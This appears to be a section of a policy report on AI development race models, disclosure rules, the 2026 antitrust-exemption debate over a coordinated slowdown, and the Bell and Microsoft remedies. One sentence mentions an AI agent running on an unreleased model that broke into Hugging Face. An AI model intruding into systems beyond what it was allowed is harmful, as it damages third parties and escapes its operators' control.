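None of the AI models covers collusion. Besanson names tacit collusion on service quality as a question for later work, and the model has only one provider, so it can't represent collusion between providers. The risk is greatest where a few companies sell similar things and watch each other closely, as in the market for large-scale computing. Investments by several cloud companies in the same developer could add to the risk, since they give competitors a shared interest and sometimes shared information.

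The obvious safeguard is to give detailed figures to an auditor and publish only averages, after a delay. In the worked example, however, a developer that sees only last quarter's averages cannot tell that its own requests are waiting in a slower queue, so it will not leave. The number of customers who switch goes from ten back to thirty, and the number who go elsewhere falls from forty-five back to ten. The cloud owner gains $220 again, and deterrence then depends on how often the auditor catches the owner and how large the penalty is.

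## Models of safety in AI development races

None of the models of foreclosure includes the chance that an AI system causes a disaster. Researchers have studied that risk separately, in models where developers trade speed against safety. In these models, the risk depends on the number of developers, which separation could change, and on what developers know about one another, which disclosure changes.

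Most of this research builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, and the losers' safety levels don't affect that probability.

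A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability counts compared with corner-cutting, so a team gains little by cutting corners when µ is high. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

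### A race between two teams

Suppose there are two teams, with µ at 1.5 and enmity at 1. Team A has a capability of 1.0 and team B has 0.7.

If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. Here that is 0.75. Neither team gains by going slightly lower. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/1.5, and because a win is worth 0.75, it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.005. A wins, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent.

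If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half its capability. A picks 0.5 and B picks 0.35. A wins again, with a 50 percent risk.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap between the teams divided by their enmity, *e*. If team A leads team B by 0.3 and enmity is 1, B gets nothing from A's success and would drop every precaution to win, which would give it a score of 0.7. A can match that score only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, A can keep its safety at 0.6. B would then have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to win, and letting A win is already worth 0.3 to B (half of 0.6).

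Public knowledge did harm here because the teams were close. Had A drawn 1.4 and B 0.2, B would have had no hope, and A could have taken every precaution. With private knowledge A would have chosen 0.7 and run a 30 percent risk for no reason. The formulas in the paper average over all possible draws, and with µ at 1.5 they give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
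|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row, but this does not always hold. More teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 0.5 percent with five teams and about 2 percent with two. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that dividing teams would help only in "very specific situations", since the divided teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

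The finding about information is weaker than the paper's phrase "the curse of too much information" suggests. Risk is lowest in every case when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But leading developers now have a fair idea of their own capability, so the relevant comparison for disclosure law is between the last two rows. The difference there is small, and it reverses when enmity is halved. It is larger when µ is higher. At µ = 3 and enmity 1, publishing capabilities raises the risk for two teams from 15 to 30 percent.

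### Luck and the missile race

In that model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their version has two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how reliably a lead turns into victory. The winner is random at *m* = 0, while at *m* = 6 a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent.

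More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety gives a larger chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the model's main example, with enmity at 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness (*m*) rises above about 6. When luck matters more, evenly matched rivals gain less from cutting corners and stop doing it, but a state that privately believes it is behind keeps taking risks.

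The historical cases in the article illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed in a large Soviet lead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. An honest count that Washington could check might have reduced its alarm. The launch of Sputnik was a true and public disclosure by a close rival, and it sped up an American satellite programme that Eisenhower had been content to run slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit the model, so they are not a test of it, though the missile case does show that exaggerated claims that a rival cannot verify can do more damage than silence or the truth.

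Nobody has measured decisiveness for frontier AI, and the article acknowledges that it is hard to quantify. A second extension, in which the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, is easier to apply. Each side then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and takes fewer precautions. The agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so a company can cause an accident without winning the race or even launching a product.

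### Seeing a rival slow down

Both models let each player choose its safety level only once, whereas real developers watch each other for years and can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance a technology until each stops for good, while the risk of a disaster that ends all profits grows. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

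Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by allowing that the rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling trust, faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better, since a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. They call transparency "double-edged" for this reason. A law that improves disclosure only slightly might therefore make things worse, though this is a possibility in a two-firm model and they do not estimate its likelihood.

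Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to the current policy argument. In its model, firms can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and public preparedness, rises at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced firm is above it. "Pacing" means staying at the threshold as it rises. Internal models stay hidden for a fixed time before release, so a firm can race in secret for that long.

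The result depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. If the danger is low, firms race regardless of disclosure. If it is high enough, they can sustain pacing however long a breach stays secret. In between, the outcome depends on how long the secrecy lasts. With the profit and discount values from one of the paper's figures and a constant danger of 0.75 above the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.36 if the rival finds out immediately and races too, and 0.44 if the rival never finds out, so a firm keeps to the pace only if it expects its rival to discover a breach soon enough.

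Quick discovery makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, track their internal research.

### Capabilities, safety methods, rivals and regulators

The warnings about information in these papers all concern capabilities, meaning how far ahead or behind a developer is. Sharing safety methods has a different effect. In the Armstrong model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If one team publishes a technique that halves this loss of speed for everyone, the effect in the formulas is the same as doubling µ. For two teams at enmity 1, the risk falls from 50 to 15 percent when capabilities are private and from 52 to 30 percent when they are public, regardless of which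 team is ahead.

Information about safety and information about capability overlap. A better method for making a model follow instructions makes the model both safer and more useful to customers, so the company that develops the method has a reason to keep it secret, and a rival that copies it may catch up. Incident reports contain mostly safety information, because other laboratories can learn from them what went wrong without learning exactly how strong the model was.

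The effect of disclosure depends on who receives the information as well as on what is disclosed. Telling only a regulator about a developer's unreleased model doesn't change what rivals know, so it can't provoke the race to the bottom that Armstrong and colleagues describe, provided that nothing leaks. But it also can't reassure rivals, and pacing depends on that reassurance. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the government would receive summaries of the risks from internal use, so rivals would know no more about internal progress than before. The Act relies instead on the government's power to suspend a model. That power could replace a rival's threat to race if officials were willing to use it.

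As a compromise, an evaluator could examine companies' internal models and tell rivals only whether each company had kept to the agreed pace. Rivals would learn of any breach, which they need to know for the agreement to work, but not the exact size of the gap between them, which is the information that makes a close race dangerous. This depends entirely on rivals believing the evaluator, because a signal that a company could arrange for itself would be no more credible than Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles.

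Disclosure to customers can also help. *Should there be just one western AGI project* points out that competing developers may race to the top, by building safer systems, to the extent that customers want safety and can tell the difference. Armstrong's model has no customers, so it cannot show this effect. Published test results could let customers tell the difference, at least for faults that affect customers themselves. A hospital will pay for a system that invents fewer drug doses, but hardly any buyer gains much from choosing a system that is less useful to a weapon-maker.

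### Does separation add racers?

*Racing to the Precipice* counts most directly against breakups that cut one AI developer into two. It applies less directly to Jayapal's split, which would create no new developers at first. The later effects depend on whether independent developers survive because no cloud owner has a motive to squeeze them out, and on where they get funding.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explicitly models how firms spend money in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms moves some of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more dangerous. The Armstrong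 model has a weak point here, because each extra team adds capability without taking resources from the others. Fixing the total corrects this, and more competitors still increase the danger.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces danger when there are fewer than a critical number of firms and increases danger when there are more. Below that number, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI and can put part of the extra money into safety. Above it, a firm expects to lose from reaching AGI but races anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

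The effect of separation then follows from the assumption one makes:

| If separation... | Quantity in the models | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| keeps alive developers that a cloud owner would have driven out | more teams | rises, except where capability dominates and teams know only their own |
| spreads the same money over more developers | less per firm, more firms | rises |
| cuts off cloud companies' investment, with few developers in the race | less per firm, below the critical number | rises |
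| cuts off that investment, with many developers in the race | less per firm, above the critical number | falls |
| stops the winner from extending its lead into cloud, search or retail | winning is worth less, so lower enmity | falls |
| bans shareholdings that let one investor profit from several developers | higher enmity | rises |

The last two rows extend the Armstrong model beyond the original paper. In the model, enmity is the share of the prize that a team loses if a rival wins. A company loses less if it owns part of its rival, or if winning would bring it a smaller business empire. The effect of shareholding is probably weak, because investors seldom decide how long a laboratory spends on testing.

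Jayapal's ban on cross-equity stakes seems likely to affect developers' funding first, and the effect of that on safety depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number of firms, which no one has estimated. These race models therefore don't show that separating cloud businesses from AI models would make AI more dangerous. They do weaken the claim that it would make AI safer, because several of the ways it could help competition would also bring more developers into the race. They measure only the risk of disaster, so a single developer with no rivals would score well in most of them, regardless of what it charged or how it used its power.

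### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Since each developer says it would slow down if the others did, they could agree to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In mid-September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking for an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss joint limits on the speed of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations on the idea within hours.

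The companies start from the coordination problem in the race models, that a firm that slows down alone loses its place and may not make anyone safer. They add that the law makes it risky to slow down together, because an agreement between competitors to produce less, or later, is the classic cartel offence. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists output restrictions, price fixing, market allocation and the exchange of sensitive information as the antitrust concerns that cooperation between laboratories raises, and argues that even a remote threat of prosecution may deter useful work. The government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which might have reassured the laboratories, ceased to apply in 2024.

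Private plaintiffs have already made the antitrust threat less remote. On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The complaint does not prove that such an agreement exists. But the best argument for an exemption written by Congress is that a statute could stop subscribers from suing, which a friendly regulator can't do.

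FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers, The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He later said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere is a smaller competitor and would have to follow those rules.

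Other officials argued that the law already allows companies to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm analysis, reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, sees no need for an exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to talk about safety and had been doing so for weeks.

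Much of this reassurance doesn't address a coordinated slowdown. The 2014 statement covers attack signatures and defences, and the law firm notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. The legal line thus falls close to the one between safety methods and capabilities. Companies can probably share methods already, and only an agreed slowdown may need an exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for such a slowdown. Amodei had described a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which sounds much more limited.

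*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, helps to judge the suspicion that AI companies want a joint slowdown to keep out competitors. In its model, development costs nothing and equal progress by both firms raises both firms' profits, so the only commercial reason to slow down together is to avoid disaster. Real training runs are expensive. If rivalry forces companies to spend money that none of them earns back, a joint slowdown pays even if the danger is imaginary, and the chairman is right to be wary. The model also suggests a way to test proposals. When the leader slows down, the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up, which adds no danger because only the most advanced system creates risk. A proposal that slowed the leaders and let Cohere catch up would fit the model. One that froze every company in place, or required newcomers to get a costly licence, would look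 much more like an attempt to keep out competitors.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected the exemption on 30 September, along with any role for the companies in writing the rules. The day before, AI executives had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Hawley preferred liability, and MeriTalk reported that he planned a bill to make companies pay for harm done by agents they had designed recklessly, and to make users pay if they deployed them recklessly. Liability gives developers more reason to avoid a disaster, and it requires no agreement among rivals. It suits the harms Hawley named, a crashed emergency room or a bank that shuts down. It is weak against a catastrophe that causes more damage than the company's assets could cover, because a court could collect only a fraction of the damage. It also needs evidence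 of how a company designed its agent, so it would work better alongside model documentation and audit access.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published by the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly research group, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They propose instead a way to structure safety talks until Washington has leadership they consider serious. They accept that companies have legitimate matters to discuss but deny that companies need immunity to discuss them. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreed slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

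Mandated disclosure could make part of the dispute unnecessary. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace themselves without a contract. Each holds back because it can see the other doing so and expects a race if it stops holding back. A law requiring firms to let an evaluator report on their internal progress would let competitors see each other's progress without meeting. Because prompt information about rivals can also help companies collude on prices, the evaluator would have to report on capability and leave out prices, customers and computing capacity.

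## Bell's 1956 patent licensing and its 1984 breakup compared

The U.S. government applied both remedies to the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones for much of the twentieth century. In 1956 it made Bell license its patents but left the company whole, and in 1984 it broke Bell up. Two overlapping teams of economists have estimated how each remedy affected innovation. Bell's history is therefore a partial test of the claim that a company left whole will keep shutting out its rivals no matter what it has to share.

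In 1956 Bell's parent company, AT&T, owned Bell Laboratories, which did its research, and Western Electric, which made more than 90 percent of American telephone equipment. AT&T's local operating companies controlled 85 percent of the country's local telephone facilities and bought their equipment from Western Electric, which left rival manufacturers with few potential customers.

### The terms of the 1956 decree

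The Justice Department sued in January 1949 to make AT&T give up Western Electric, which would then split into three competing companies, and buy its equipment through competitive bidding. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied to keep the company together, and in January 1956 the government settled for much less. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey later noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981) that its predecessor had taken no testimony and decided no issue of fact or law.

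Under the settlement, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge to anyone who asked, except three large companies that already exchanged patents with it. This compulsory licensing covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired patents in the country. Bell could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents.

Compulsory licensing differs from mandated disclosure because patented inventions are already public. The 1956 decree therefore mainly gave other companies permission to use inventions they could already read about. It also required Bell to supply some technical information, but it did not require the operating companies to buy or connect equipment made outside Bell.

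The decree also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications. AT&T had to sell its subsidiary Westrex, which specialised in sound-recording equipment for films, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting. Within telecommunications the decree was purely a conduct remedy, but in other industries it combined free licences with structural separation.

AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, and investors seem to have thought the settlement would be mild. Its shares outperformed the rest of the Dow Jones index by about 11 percent early that year, while its managers were discussing a settlement with the Attorney General. Bell also found a way to soften the terms. Only patents issued before the decree would be royalty-free, and from early 1955 Bell's pending applications took longer than other companies' to be granted. Any disclosure duty with a cut-off date creates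 the same incentive to delay.

### What the free licences did

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect through citations. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even when a licence to use them is free, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The team matched 4,533 Bell patents issued before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other companies that had the same year, technology class and number of citations by 1949.

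Until 1954, other companies cited the Bell patents and the comparison patents at about the same rate. They began citing the Bell patents more in 1955, as word of the settlement spread, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Every 100 Bell patents drew about 13.5 citations a year from other companies, 17 percent more than the roughly 11.5 they would have drawn without the decree.

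Citations to Bell's patents did not rise among the three companies that the decree left out and a fourth that already shared patents with Bell. These four accounted for 12 percent of citations to Bell's patents. If the patents had simply covered technologies that were about to grow quickly, the four would probably have cited them more too.

Most of the increase came from lone inventors and from young companies with few patents, which had little to offer Bell in a patent exchange. Citations from this group rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else.

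Bell cited its own patents slightly less, but its research did not shrink. Staff at Bell Laboratories grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, and the company shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business still open to it. Watzinger and colleagues valued the extra inventions at no more than $5.7 billion, a figure that assumes none of the citing inventions would have existed without the licensing.

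### The market the lawsuit was about

Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in citations in telephone equipment, the business over which the government had sued. They sorted the citing patents by how likely equipment makers were to use them, and almost all the extra citations came from unrelated fields. In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again reported a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

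Their explanation is that Bell still controlled the buyers. Its operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could build Bell's designs without paying royalties and still have no customers. Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, had anticipated this in 1954, when he called compulsory licensing at reasonable rates "only good window dressing".

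The statistics support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests, because they compare numbers of citations and far fewer patents belonged to telecommunications in the first place. Dividing the 2017 paper's estimates by the citations it implies without the decree gives percentages:

| Source of the new patents | Expected citations per 100 Bell patents a year | Extra citations | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
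| All other companies | 11.5 | 2.0 | 17% |
| Young, small companies and lone inventors | 4.4 | 1.4 | 32% |
| The same group, outside telecommunications | 3.5 | 1.1 | 31% |
| The same group, in telecommunications | 0.9 | 0.3 | 33% |

The proportional rise for small newcomers was about the same in both fields. The telecommunications figure is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a small fall to a rise of about three-quarters. The citation data therefore cannot establish that free licences did not increase innovation in telephone equipment.

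Bell's market share is better evidence of how licensing affected competition. Compulsory licensing may have helped inventors, but it did not open the market. After more than fifteen years of it, Western Electric still had 82 percent of the American equipment market in the early 1970s.

A month after the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) cited the Bell study to suggest that free licensing might be an effective remedy where innovation is the main concern. Its summary left out that the gains had come in markets where Bell did not compete and that the decree had just barred it from entering.

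### The transistor licences

Bell's handling of the transistor, which its scientists invented in 1947, is closer to what supporters of mandated disclosure want. With the lawsuit pending, Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to its market power, so they offered every company the same licence. In April 1952 they also held a nine-day symposium for more than 100 people from 40 companies, which included a factory visit. Thirty companies paid a $25,000 advance for a licence.

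Citations to the transistor patents rose from 1953 and ended up about 52 percent above those to matched patents. They did not jump again in 1956, when the royalty fell from 2 percent to nothing, so equal access and practical teaching may have mattered more than the price. The estimate is shaky because it rests on about 200 patents and no comparison group could really match an invention as important as the transistor. Foreign companies, which got free licences after 1956 but no technical assistance, responded less than American ones. This is consistent with know-how having mattered, though foreign companies differed in other ways too.

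### The 1984 separation

Competitors kept complaining, and in 1974 the Justice Department sued again, this time over long-distance calls as well as equipment. Microwave radio could now carry those calls in place of copper wire, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1987). New companies could therefore compete with AT&T if Bell connected them to customers through its local networks.

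AT&T settled in January 1982. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) amended the 1956 decree, so the breakup was legally a revision of the licensing order. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. Its local operating companies became seven independent regional companies, the "Baby Bells", on 1 January 1984. The Baby Bells had to give all long-distance carriers equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment.

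Western Electric's share of the buyers' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates how the breakup affected invention. Within 75 patent subclasses, it compares the technology groups in which Bell received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with the groups in which Bell received fewer. Patenting by US inventors followed the same path in both sets of groups until the breakup was announced. From 1982 to 1990 it grew faster in the groups with at least five Bell patents, by 19 percent on average (95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent). That amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year, or about 2.6 percent of all patents granted to US inventors.

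Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase, which was 21 percent excluding Bell's own patents. About half of it came from companies that already held patents in the same subclass. Newcomers had gained the most in the 1950s, whereas many capable firms in the 1980s seem to have been waiting for a willing buyer.

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed without the breakup, using companies whose patenting had followed a similar course, mostly IBM and Kodak. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a drop equal to 24 percent of Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations, compared with a separate estimate for such patents. Using IBM for comparison may exaggerate Bell's drop, because the government dropped its case against IBM on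 the day it announced the Bell settlement, which may have encouraged IBM to patent more. The data also stop in 1990, too soon to show whether the breakup damaged basic research that takes decades to produce results.

### Doubts about the 19 percent

Other rules changed in the same years. New federal regulations for data services took effect in 1980, software became easier to patent in 1981, and a new appeals court that strengthened patent holders' rights opened in 1982. When Watzinger and Schnitzer excluded software and data patents, the effect fell only to 16 percent. The new court affected every technology, so comparing patents within subclasses should remove most of its influence. Companies might also have patented more without inventing more, but research spending in telecommunications also rose, from about 4 to about 6 percent of sales in 1983.

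The comparison groups are a bigger worry, because some of them are also telecommunications fields. In the subclass for transmitting digital information, they include the routing of data packets and the monitoring of packet networks, where Bell held few or no patents before 1974. The 19 percent estimate is too low if the breakup also encouraged invention in these fields, and too high if inventors left them for Bell's old fields.

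Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise, about 15 percent, after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, and they present it as a sign that the Bell result was no coincidence. It adds little support because their method is biased towards finding a rise. Patent records before 1910 rarely name the owner, so they counted a subclass as related to oil if at least one of its patents from the 1930s had the word "oil" in its title or its owner's name. A subclass that had grown quickly since 1911, for whatever reason, was more likely to contain such a patent.

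### What the pair can show

The two headline figures measure different things. The 17 percent figure covers citations to Bell's old patents, while the 19 percent figure covers all new patents in the fields where Bell had worked. The 2017 paper also reports a figure more comparable to the 1984 one. In technologies where Bell had to license at least one patent, other companies' patenting rose by about 25 percent between 1955 and 1960. On that measure, licensing did at least as well as the breakup. But the rise was smaller in telecommunications, and it began in 1953, before anyone knew the terms of the decree.

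Both remedies were combined with other measures. The 1956 licences worked best in industries that Bell could no longer enter, where a company could build on Bell's patents without fearing Bell as a competitor. The 1984 separation came with a duty of equal access. The economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston argued in 2003 that more regulation would have been enough. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that the government had tried such measures for decades, including the compulsory licensing of 1956, and that innovation still rose when the breakup came. This is a fair answer on whether the old rules had been enough, but it does not show how much of the gain came from separation and how much from the equal-access duty in the same decree.

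The order of events also limits the comparison. The breakup came after almost 28 years of compulsory licensing, which had already given rivals access to much of Bell's technology, so this history cannot show what separation would have achieved without licensing. The evidence is strongest on a narrower point, that sharing technology did not open a market in which the seller owned the main buyer.

The breakup also had drawbacks that patent counts don't measure, as Watzinger and Schnitzer acknowledge. Foreign manufacturers won many of the new customers. The United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a $2.6 billion deficit by 1988. That would matter a great deal in any debate about AI companies that compete with Chinese ones. PYMNTS's *AT&T* (2026) describes a huge company that was split up in two years with minimal adverse effects, and cites this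 as evidence against the view that such divestitures must fail. Bell was unusually easy to divide, though, because the local operating companies already existed as separate businesses.

### Where AI companies resemble Bell

On the website ProMarket, Schnitzer and Watzinger set two conditions for applying the lesson of Bell's 1984 breakup to today's technology companies. The company must control an essential facility, something rivals cannot do without, and use it to exclude them from related markets. Competitors must also be ready to enter once the exclusion stops. Schnitzer and Watzinger do not say whether any particular company meets both conditions.

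AI seems to meet the second condition, since many developers already sell models that compete with those of the cloud companies. The first condition is doubtful for computing power, because Bell's operating companies each had a local monopoly, whereas the large clouds compete for developers. A chip shortage could still leave a developer without an alternative provider for months at a time.

The closest match to Western Electric is in chips. Google designs its own, so a new chip maker hoping to sell to Google competes with Google's own chips. Free licences to Google's chip patents would not make Google buy from the new company. The resemblance is far from complete, because the cloud companies also buy many chips from Nvidia. Office software, search engines and phones are more like Bell's local lines, since their owners can decide which AI assistant reaches the user.

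Bell also had an unusual motive to keep rivals out of equipment and long distance. Regulators held down the price of local calls, which gave it a reason to seek its profits in those other markets. A cloud company can charge more for computing, so its motive to exclude rivals may be weaker. A conduct rule that capped the price of computing would strengthen that motive.

Bell could also earn a regulated return on its costs whether or not rivals used its inventions, which helps explain why it kept investing in research after licensing its patents for free. AI developers have no such guarantee, so a duty to share their technology could reduce their research more than it did at Bell.

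For disclosure, the most important difference between Bell and AI companies is that AI companies keep much of their knowledge secret, so a licence to their patents would leave out the training methods, data and model weights. Their knowledge also ages much faster. Bell's patents in the study had about four years left on average in 1956 and were still worth using, while a leading AI model may be out of date within a year.

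Some decrees required more than Bell's. According to summaries held by the U.S. Department of Justice, a maker of tabulating machines, evidently IBM, had to give licensees technical information for five years, and two makers of electrical alloys accepted a similar duty. But even these decrees covered products that changed slowly. An AI developer that connects its assistant to another company's software needs an interoperability specification that stays correct after every update, and it needs the software's owner to keep the connection open. American courts tried to enforce this kind of duty against Microsoft starting in 2002.

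## Microsoft's protocol documentation after its breakup order was overturned

Microsoft's duty to document its protocols grew out of a failed attempt to break up the company. In the late 1990s nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows, and most programs ran only on Windows, so customers had little reason to buy anything else. Netscape's web browser and Sun Microsystems' Java technologies threatened to change this. Both were middleware, software that runs on top of an operating system and can run other programs. If enough developers had written for middleware, their programs would have worked on any computer with that middleware. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in 1998, and the courts found that Microsoft had illegally used contracts and product design to keep Netscape and Java from spreading.

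In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for applications such as Office. The Windows monopoly would have survived the split. The government wanted an applications company that would profit from selling its programs for rival operating systems too. Jackson's order also included a broad disclosure duty and would have let computer makers and software developers examine the Windows source code, the human-readable text of the program. With separation alone, the operating-systems company would have kept Windows for both personal computers and servers, the machines that store files and run programs for a network, so it would still have profited from making rival servers work badly with Windows PCs.

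### The 2001 test for divestiture

A federal appeals court reversed the whole remedy in June 2001 because Jackson had not held a hearing on it or explained how it would restore competition, and because the appeals court had rejected some of the legal findings behind it. The law professor William Page and the former software developer Seldon Childers describe the court's guidance for any new order in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007). They write that the court doubted that divestiture suited a "unitary company", meaning one that had grown as a single business and had no obvious place to divide it. The court also wanted evidence of a sufficient causal link between the illegal conduct and the company's dominance. That evidence was thin, because nobody had proved that Netscape or Java would have become a serious rival to Windows if Microsoft had left them alone, and the courts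 had only inferred that the conduct helped to preserve the monopoly.

The same test would make it hard to break up an AI company through an antitrust suit. A cloud company that built its own model division would probably count as unitary, and the plaintiffs would have to show that its dominance came from illegal conduct, even though the cost of data centres could also explain it. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a line-of-business ban, as Jayapal proposes, because the ban would not depend on wrongdoing.

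After the ruling, the plaintiffs dropped their request for a breakup. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who took over the case, ordered the parties into settlement talks, and in November 2001 Microsoft reached an agreement with the United States and nine states. California and several other states held out for royalty-free disclosure of far more technical information. Kollar-Kotelly refused, partly because she thought free licences would amount to a forced divestiture of assets. The Bell decree had required free licences for thousands of patents. In November 2002 she entered nearly identical judgments for both groups of states, set to last five years.

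### What Microsoft had to disclose

The judgments, usually called the decree, imposed two main disclosure duties on Microsoft. One covered application programming interfaces, the commands programs use to access Windows functions. Microsoft had to publish the ones its own middleware used. It had published about 290 by July 2003, and few disputes followed. Microsoft already wrote this kind of documentation because outside developers' programs make Windows more valuable.

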